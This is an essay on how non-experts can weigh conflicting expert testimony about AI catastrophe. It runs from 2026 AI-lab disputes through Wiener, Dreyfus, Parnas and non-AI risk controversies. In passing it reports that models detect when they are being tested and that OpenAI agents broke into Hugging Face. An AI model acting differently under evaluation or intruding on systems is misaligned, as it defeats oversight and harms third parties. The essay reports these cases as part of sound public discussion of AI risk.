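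Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, faced this problem in October 2026. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, published there, he described reading a RAND report on existential risk that a friend had pointed him to (not the extinction study that Cantrill recommends). He had already written off the best-known people who warn about the subject. He liked the report's proposals, which were broadly to make sure that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them and to give public institutions a say. But he found that its citations led overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them. These were the people he distrusted, so he didn't think the report was the independent source he had hoped for.

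If Marshall describes the footnotes correctly, they are a reason for suspicion, but shared citations do not prove dependence, because people also cite work they have checked. Goldman allows that an expert who looks for flaws in another's reasons and finds none adds evidence, because that expert might have found some. Bostrom wrote one of the best-known books on the subject, so a careful report would probably cite him whether it agreed with him or not. The important question is whether RAND's authors would have reached a different conclusion if Bostrom had been wrong. A reader can look for signs of this by checking whether they ever disagree with the people they cite, or adopt probabilities without comment. Their proposal for public control may not depend on Bostrom at all, since Marshall supports it by comparing AI with munitions and nuclear power.

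Experts who cite different sources haven't necessarily reached their views independently. Goldman points out that people in the same field have very often learned from the same person. Sceptics about AI risk who trained in the same departments, for example, may share assumptions that don't appear in their citations.

Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners award them to people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The Turing Award is good evidence that other computer scientists admire the three winners' work on neural networks, but poor evidence that any of them can forecast a catastrophe. A novice also can't use it to choose between them, since all three won it.

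### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Goldman thinks a novice should favour an expert who has no reason to distort the truth over one who does. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as companies paying to study drugs that already look promising. Even so, because so few company-funded studies reach unfavourable conclusions, a reader learns little from one that praises a drug and more from one that criticises it.

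With AI, it is hard to find anyone who has no stake in the answer. Many employees own shares in their companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading, though its value has since fallen towards $1 trillion. Shareholders have a reason to play down dangers that might bring regulation, but they may also gain from playing them up, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

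Former employees can speak more freely, but they may have a grievance, shares in their old company or a new venture. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and alarm about safety presumably brings it more work. The remark is also hearsay, and a reader can't tell how many researchers he means or how they reached that view.

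Campaigners attract donations and attention when people are frightened. Some may also have a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, published by The Information before the flotation, reported that "enormous riches" were about to reach non-profits and philanthropies. Any safety group that hopes for some of this money has an interest in Anthropic's share price. Critics of the extinction warnings have interests too. An academic who studies biased algorithms competes for grants and headlines with people who work on extinction risk, and LeCun was working for a company that builds AI when he dismissed the danger.

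Novices can rarely choose an expert who has no stake in the answer. It is more useful to ask which answer would benefit each expert, and to give extra weight to statements that go against that expert's interests.

### What insiders know

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the main stage of training, before developers adjust a model's behaviour), resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Some people's suspicion that such warnings are a way of advertising the product doesn't fit Coxon well. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), and he criticised OpenAI even though he still has equity in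 it.

Coxon's giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. His job put him in a good position to know some of what he said. He told Mills that models can detect when someone is testing them and that this is now "just a daily fact" of the work. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that companies under pressure to race would cut corners later. That is a forecast about how firms behave in competition, and someone who had studied aircraft makers or banks might make it just as well.

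Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The two men worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so a novice should not multiply the odds by 3 a second time because Hubinger agrees about extinction. His admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is better evidence, because he runs the work in question and said this about two months before the company's initial public offering, when it could only have embarrassed the company.

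In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Outsiders can't see the company's investigation, and both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important.

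The dismissals affect how a novice should interpret other employees' silence, though they are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The three researchers feared that the company's handling of the matter had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If they are right, most employees will keep quiet whether or not they have seen something dangerous, so their silence is hardly reassuring.

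Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published the day before OpenAI gave its account. Reiner Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, distinguishes specialists, who apply the rules of their field to familiar problems, from commentators, who interpret events for the public and sometimes call for action. Bengio was speaking as a commentator, because he can't work out from how neural networks learn whether a worried researcher does more good inside a company or outside it. He also founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, that could employ some of those who leave. If many people follow his advice, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, and polls of employees will become more reassuring even if no AI system has become safer.

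### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people cannot judge this today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something about it. The novice can then ask that person which other astronomers are good.

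Forecasts of extinction barely help a non-expert choose between experts. If one comes true, nobody will be left to compare them. Survival is also weak evidence, because both sides consider it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, and a firm sceptic gives it close to 100%. Surviving the decade would therefore raise the odds that the sceptic is right, rather than the forecaster, by a factor of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

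Novices therefore have to judge experts by their smaller, shorter-term predictions. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong, and anyone can check this by visiting a hospital. But according to Coxon, models that can detect when they are being tested were science fiction not long ago. One miss and one hit are too little evidence to judge either camp, though researchers have measured forecasters' track records more systematically.

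### What a search engine can settle

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to believe about science. She would have them check a person's expertise, honesty, and responsibility. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and the field's leaders. Conflicts of interest or cherry-picked data count against a person's honesty. Responsible experts submit their work to their peers and answer objections instead of repeating claims that others have refuted. The layperson should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

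Anderson tried this on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia. One survey found that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to it. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

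Many Americans did not reach this conclusion, even though it was easy to find. Anderson attributes this partly to people's habit of trusting experts whose claims suit their values. In an experiment she cites, people read about authors with strong academic credentials. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him or her a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. Marshall may be prone to the same mistake, because one of his reasons for distrusting Bostrom's circle is that he finds their values "highly questionable". People with strange ethics can still be right about AI, and readers who admire the circle's ethics should be just as careful not to believe its claims for that reason.

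Anderson's method works less well for AI catastrophe. She ranks people by their expertise in a field, but this subject spans several fields. She also marks people down for taking their ideas to the public before making their case to other experts, and much of the argument in the autumn of 2026 took place on social media. Most importantly, experts have no consensus, partly because, as a survey by Severin Field suggests, many AI experts are unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety.

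Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement where experts have not reached a consensus. That does not mean acting as if the risk were zero. If a voter thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right, the voter's own estimate should be about 5%. Even a voter who gives the sceptic's figure nine times as much weight as Hubinger's should arrive at about 1.1%, eleven times the sceptic's figure. The danger of averaging is that anyone can pull the result up by naming an enormous number, so it still matters whose estimates deserve any weight.

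### Whether the tests themselves take expertise

Some philosophers object that novices can't use these tests properly without the expertise they lack. In Anderson's own example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, and a palaeontologist replies by listing fossil ancestors of the whale. If the denier merely repeats the claim, a layperson can see that this is no answer. But if the denier says that two of those animals were reptiles, that looks like a proper answer, and only someone who knows about fossils can tell that it is false. Likewise, a reader would need some idea of what a thorough check would have found to tell whether RAND's authors had checked Bostrom's arguments or simply adopted them.

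The tests can be useful without being decisive. A novice who knows nothing about neural networks can still notice that an expert has ignored an objection, owns shares in the company under discussion or made a prediction that failed. Each of these should shift the novice's confidence in that expert a little. Experts also depend on such clues outside their own field, as a virologist must when judging an AI researcher's predictions about next year's models.

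But these clues are better for spotting careless or compromised experts than for settling a disagreement between good ones. They were enough for climate change because nearly everyone who failed Anderson's tests was on the same side. Hinton and LeCun are both leaders in their field and have defended their views in public for years, so a layperson who applies the tests carefully will probably end up less certain than either of them.

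## Past disputes between programmers and outsiders about computers

Nobody can yet tell who is right about AI catastrophe. But people who build computer systems have been arguing with their critics since at least 1960, and some of the old predictions can now be checked.

### The checkers program that beat its programmer

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that machines that learn could go beyond their designers' understanding. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

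A simple game-playing program scores every possible move with a formula such as this one, and plays the move with the highest score:

score = a × (pieces gained) + b × (extra freedom to move)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 5 and b is 1. A move that wins a piece but loses two units of freedom scores 5 − 2 = 3. A move that wins nothing but gains two units scores 2, so the program takes the piece. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts a and b to fit the ones that were won. If a falls to 3, taking the piece scores only 1, and the program plays the other move. The programmer chose what to count and how to adjust the weights, but not the final weights. Wiener reported that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

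Wiener described a danger that could arise without malice, from machines working faster than people can follow towards a badly stated goal. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles might win by the games' scoring system even though the country was destroyed.

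Samuel replied in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Part of this quarrel was about the words "put in". Samuel put in the rule that produced the weights, so in one sense he put in the weights too, as someone who writes a program to calculate pi has put in its billionth digit. Wiener could have accepted that, since he thought people could probably understand any machine they built, sooner or later. But on this reading programmers also put in their bugs, so nothing a computer did could count against Samuel's statement, which makes it useless for judging danger.

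The rest of the dispute was about whether programmers know what they have put into a machine in time to intervene. Experience with later AI systems has settled this in Wiener's favour. Even the developers of a language model have to run it to find out how it behaves. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and it is little comfort that the break-in resulted from things its engineers had put in.

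Those systems have not settled whether the result will be disastrous. Wiener thought that no slave could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and that the same was true of machines. Samuel never accepted the warning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, in drafts of a comment on an older paper of Wiener's, he described Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid" and thought that events had largely shown it to be unjustified, which was fair for the computers of those twenty years.

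Samuel also noticed that Wiener was poor at predicting specifics. Although Wiener was right about a general feature of learning machines, he was wrong about which jobs they would do first. In the early 1950s he expected automatic factories and doubted that computers would soon take over the work of translators and filing clerks. By 1981 computers were mostly processing information, and the automatic factory had still not fully arrived.

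Wiener knew the mathematics of such machines as well as almost anyone, so this was not a layman's victory over a programmer. He also described the view he was attacking, that a machine produces only what someone put into it, as the attitude of "the man in the street". Samuel, who had written the program, shared that view.

### A philosopher at RAND

Wiener sometimes took other people's claims on trust. In 1959 he told an audience of philosophers that chess programs could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle of a game. The following year the best-known chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice. Both facts come from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), in which a philosopher argued that the whole field of AI research was on the wrong track.

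Hubert Dreyfus taught at MIT and was not a programmer. RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led (Brey, 2001). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important theorem. Dreyfus compared such claims with the results. The chess program had not improved in five years. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on automatic translation, with little success. One authority had praised a computer for a proof about triangles that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credited it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

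This work took patience, a library and a willingness to annoy people, but no programming, so it is a good example of what an outsider can contribute.

Dreyfus then went further and argued that no program for a digital computer could match people's ability to notice things at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential from what is accidental, and cope with ambiguity. Someone betting on a horse, for example, might need to know that it was allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner. No list of such facts is ever complete, so a computer working from one would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought digital computers could manage tic-tac-toe, but that playing chess well would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain.

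Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, pointed out that this is true of people too, unless they are superhuman. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is long and often rude, but it contains one precise charge, which is that Dreyfus concluded a problem had no solution when a particular algorithm (a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow) failed to solve it. Papert's most striking example was finding an item in a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could only check the items one after another, which can take a million steps for a million names. But if the names are in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the right name, and repeat. This takes only about twenty steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

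Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 as the number in checkers, so looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶ (729 million) sequences in chess and 7⁶ (about 118,000) in checkers. Dreyfus treated this as a difference in kind, but Papert thought it was a difference in quantity that bigger computers or better methods of discarding bad moves could overcome. He complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

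Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". While his next paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He had a point, and losing at chess did not make him wrong about the mind. But he had used the poor performance of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to its limits, so he could hardly treat Greenblatt's program as irrelevant.

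Later events partly supported each of them. AI researchers eventually credited Dreyfus with seeing the weakness of rule-based AI, in which people write what the computer should know as explicit rules. Twenty years after his report, Parnas, an experienced software engineer, described the same pattern in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that the rules in such programs cover a few obvious cases but fail in general, and that the programmer leaves the other cases to future researchers, but the improved version often never appears. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion also passed without one, about two months before the date on Papert's memo. Papert nevertheless wrote that Simon could more easily be accused of underestimating what AI would do.

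But digital computers have passed the limits that Dreyfus set for them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and a program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Computers now translate and converse. Dreyfus was right about written rules, and language models learn from examples instead of following them. But these models run on digital computers, which he said would not be enough.

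Papert remarked that his Aunt Agatha also believed machines could never be like people, and that the question was whether Dreyfus had found better reasons. The reasons Dreyfus got from checking the record were better, but his bad ones came from not knowing what programmers knew about algorithms. Dreyfus was criticized for underrating computers, whereas Brooks later criticized outsiders who overrate them.

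### Software that nobody could rehearse

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, would have needed software to detect a launch, track the warheads, tell them from decoys and aim weapons at them, all within about half an hour. The Pentagon appointed a panel of computing experts at $1,000 a day, according to *SDI* (Parnas, 1988). David Parnas, the engineer who had harshly criticized rule-based AI, joined the panel but resigned in June 1985, leaving eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever be able to trust the software.

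He had spent more than twenty years on software research, including eight years working part of the time on programs for military aircraft. He still advised the Navy, and The New York Times (1985) reported that he had no objection to weapons development in general.

His first argument was that software differs from the things other engineers build. A beam that holds both ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will almost certainly hold eleven, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the beam. But a single unusual input can send a program down a path that nobody has tested, and there are too many paths to test them all. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years.

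Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and repairing what breaks. Parnas described the Navy flying programmers to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. This approach would not work for a missile defence, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test or fix a bug during the real one, and the enemy could change its decoys on the day. Parnas called himself "not a modest man", but said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

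Parnas wrote the essays for non-programmers, and they can follow them. Anybody can see that a country cannot rehearse a nuclear war, but outsiders tended not to know how much this mattered. Parnas thought the public regarded software failures as exceptions caused by inept programmers, while professionals knew that even the best programmers could not avoid them.

Some professionals disagreed with him. In a letter, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" (McCarthy, 1985). His counterexample was AT&T's telephone-switching program, which had 50 million lines of code and had worked from the moment it was turned on. (In *Computing for SDI* (1985), his rough notes for the same argument, he put its length at about 10 million.) The comparison is weak because a telephone exchange, unlike a missile defense, doesn't face an enemy who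 redesigns attacks to defeat it.

McCarthy also hoped that mathematicians could prove the programs correct. Parnas had considered this, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while official estimates for missile defence ran to 10 million instructions. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong, as it was in Wiener's bottle factory.

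McCarthy made a better point in passing when he said that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. A system that could stop 99% of 5,000 warheads would make an attack much harder to plan, but 50 warheads would still get through, so the missiles would not be obsolete. Parnas was judging the software by Reagan's promise. The colleagues who stayed on the panel after he left had a more modest goal, at least for the early versions, which was to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners uncertain. Some of the disagreement was therefore about the purpose of the system rather than its software. Their report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed in several years. But it also called battle management the "paramount" problem of the whole project, and recommended a loosely coordinated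 design so that tests of small parts would indicate how the whole would perform.

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the "Star Wars" missile defense program. The foreword to the office's report, *SDI* (1988), calls dependable software a "formidable challenge" because realistic testing is difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported the office's conclusion that the system would likely suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, as did a member of the group he had resigned from.

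The United States never built the system, so nobody found out whether Parnas was right about it. Smaller missile defences have since failed in the way he described. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* reports that the Patriot system intercepted six targets on a test range before the 1991 Gulf War and then missed at least 28 of 29 in combat. It missed mainly because Iraqi missiles broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, which the designers had not expected. Patriot also had a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Testers had never seen the error because they restarted the computer every few hours. In Saudi Arabia the computer ran for days, and on 25 February 1991, the day before the correction arrived, the system missed a missile that killed 28 Americans.

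This is good evidence for the mechanism Parnas described but weaker evidence for his conclusion. By the US Army's count, the repaired and redesigned Patriot stopped all nine missiles aimed at defended sites in 2003, although Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft in that war. The engineers could learn from one war before the next, but they would have had no such chance with a defence against a full Soviet attack.

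### What the physicists could not calculate

The government had been taking advice on missile defence since the 1950s, mostly from physicists. Slayton's *Arguments that Count* compares how physicists and computer scientists assessed it over six decades. The early advisers knew that a defence would need fast computers, but they couldn't analyse what could go wrong with a computer, so they assessed the parts physics could handle, the radar and the missiles. A physicist can calculate how far away a radar will detect a warhead, but no equation gives the number of serious mistakes in an unwritten program.

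In the late 1960s, computing specialists argued against an earlier missile defence, and other people dismissed them as pessimists, according to Kanakia in *Who Speaks for Science?*, a report of a talk by Rebecca Slayton. By 1985 computing had become a respected science, and Parnas's resignation reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, a review of Slayton's book, writes that the Reagan administration first paid real attention to these arguments when Parnas resigned. The software experts may have been heard as much because of their new status as because of anything they had learned since the 1960s.

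In the 1950s and 1960s, capable people left the same risk out of their assessments for years, while people with different training could see it. This comes close to a blind spot. The term fits less well once the computing specialists had warned them, because the advisers and officials were then rejecting the warning rather than failing to notice the risk. By the 1980s it no longer fits. Cimbala (2014), another reviewer, quotes Slayton's finding that software was the main computing challenge from the first Pentagon studies of Star Wars. Officials knew that the software would be hard to write, but Parnas claimed that they would have no grounds for trusting it once it was written.

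Seeing this risk early required software expertise, but experts disagreed about how large it was. *Speaking as scientists*, a paper on the Star Wars debate, contrasts physicists, who reached some consensus by appealing to laws of nature, with computing professionals, who stayed divided because they had no comparable laws. A politician who wanted to proceed with Star Wars could always find a computing professional who said it was possible.

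### How much three disputes can prove

Wiener, Dreyfus and Parnas are well known partly because later events gave each of them at least some support. People rarely reprint the warnings of critics who were simply wrong, so these cases can't show how often critics are right. Even three disputes picked at random would prove little, because if each were a coin toss, the same side would win all three a quarter of the time.

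A single case is enough, though, to refute a claim that something never happens. Samuel wrote the checkers program and still dismissed a problem that its successors have made obvious, so people who build a system can miss its dangers. Technical knowledge of computers also sometimes matters, since Dreyfus made errors about algorithms that a programmer would have caught, and the physicists lacked the training to assess software. The programmers disagreed with each other too. Samuel played down a danger, Parnas gave up well-paid work to point one out, and McCarthy thought Parnas was wrong. Knowing only that all three could program would not have helped anyone decide which of them to believe.

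We can learn least from these cases about ordinary people's judgment and about catastrophes. None of the outsiders was an average voter: Wiener was a famous mathematician, Dreyfus had a commission from RAND, and the physicists advised the government. The two largest dangers in these disputes also remain untested, because no machine has yet escaped human control on the scale that worried Wiener, and the Star Wars software never had to handle a nuclear attack.

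## How laypeople have judged other technical risks

We can learn more about ordinary people's judgement from disputes over technologies other than computers. In these disputes, residents, farmers, patients and parents had to judge risks that experts disagreed about or got wrong.

### A city rules on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a piece of DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared accidentally creating a dangerous germ, and in 1974 many of them endorsed a pause on the riskiest experiments. By mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had issued guidelines that graded laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most tightly contained. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard biologists objected, and a newspaper put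 "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council suspended the research for three months and asked for a board to advise it.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to find the members, and he chose residents. In his letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious alternatives. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed biologists, he expected to struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds, since the dispute had started among biologists.

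Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the members, who included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and an academic who worked on environmental policy. Sullivan called all nine laymen, but two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, and another member was a public health nurse. None was a molecular biologist, but the panel knew a fair amount about infection, which was what the city feared.

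The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) reports that members set aside the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering and asked only whether the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

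In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported that Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said this added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules were strict enough for a P4 laboratory. In February, in a session that Dalton called stormy in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and joined the rest of the council in approving the board's recommendations.

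The decision looks sound in hindsight. Recombinant DNA turned out to pose no special danger, and much of modern medicine depends on it. The virologist David Baltimore complained that the extra rules forbade experiments the NIH allowed. But when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already debated the research and nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do.

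Praise from both camps is better evidence that the board understood the subject than one good decision, which could have been luck. The board chose sensibly among precautions that scientists had devised, including the weakened strain, an idea it took from a study at the University of Michigan. It did not discover any new hazard. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks that the whole debate, among scientists as well as on the board, was about accidents and "completely ignored" the possibility that someone might misuse the technique on purpose.

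### What the sheep farmers knew

Unlike the Cambridge board, which had to learn its subject from other people, the hill farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, already knew things that government scientists needed to know. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto their land. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas, with assurances that this would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that some British farms remained under restrictions for 26 years.

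In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne traced the bad forecast to a mistake about soil. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. A lamb on clay eats contaminated grass once, and then its contamination fades. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it.

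Some ecologists told Wynne that they had spotted this mistake and that the government had ignored them. The farmers had not spotted it, but they understood sheep. When scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there was so little of it that, as one farmer put it, the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days".

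Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had been secretive about it ever since. The scientists had a good reply. Fresh fuel, as at Chernobyl, releases about two parts of caesium-137 to one part of caesium-134. Half of the caesium-134 decays every two years and half of the caesium-137 every thirty, so after t years the ratio is:

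2 × 2^(t/2 − t/30)

The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 reaches about ten to one after five years, and Sellafield's fuel, which was usually several years old, had about that ratio. The scientists said that the caesium on the hills had Chernobyl's ratio. They later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

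The farmers were therefore partly right about Sellafield, but not because they had a better method. Thirty years of secrecy gave them good reason to distrust the authorities' confident assurances, but it was not evidence of where the caesium in a particular field had come from. Their views on the fences and the grass were much better founded, because there they had contributory expertise, though no formal qualifications. This makes the case a strong argument for consulting specialists whom scientists overlook, but a much weaker one for trusting the general public.

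### Patients who learned the science

Few of the Americans who campaigned over AIDS drugs in the 1980s started with any expertise in medical research. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) describes how they acquired it. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and worked as a waiter, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members of ACT UP, the best-known protest group. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and didn't understand a word until she had read it about ten times. The virologist Douglas Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but he later called Harrington a "very sophisticated important contributor".

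Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often turned away patients who had taken other drugs. One was Terry Sutton, who wanted to join the trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight. The activists' best argument was that desperate patients were lying to get into trials and secretly taking other medicines once they were in, so the data were often not clean and nobody knew. Suppose a hypothetical drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 10%. If 30% of the comparison group secretly take it, 17% of that group will die, and the drug will appear to save 7 patients in 100 instead of 10.

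Some medical researchers already agreed with the AIDS activists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use carefully matched patients, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary practice. The activists argued for pragmatic trials. With the support of some biostatisticians, they won broader entry rules, more varied groups of patients and permission for patients to take other medicines during trials. By 1995 they had voting seats on the NIH committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs.

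Besides their arguments, the activists had leverage, because they could bring a thousand protesters to the NIH's headquarters and researchers could not run trials without willing patients. Epstein's study is about how activists gained credibility, so it can't show that the changes led to better drugs sooner. As doubts grew about the drugs then available, some leading activists later moved back towards the stricter trials they had criticised, and other activists accused them of being seduced by science. Anyone who acquires interactional expertise runs that risk, though these activists may simply have learned why researchers cared about clean data.

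The activists were not typical patients either. Their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist, who later went to medical school, said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

### Parents, vaccines and confident opponents

Close personal knowledge can also mislead people. In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield publicly called for separate vaccines. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Measles returned, and an outbreak around Swansea, Wales, infected more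 than a thousand people in 2012–13.

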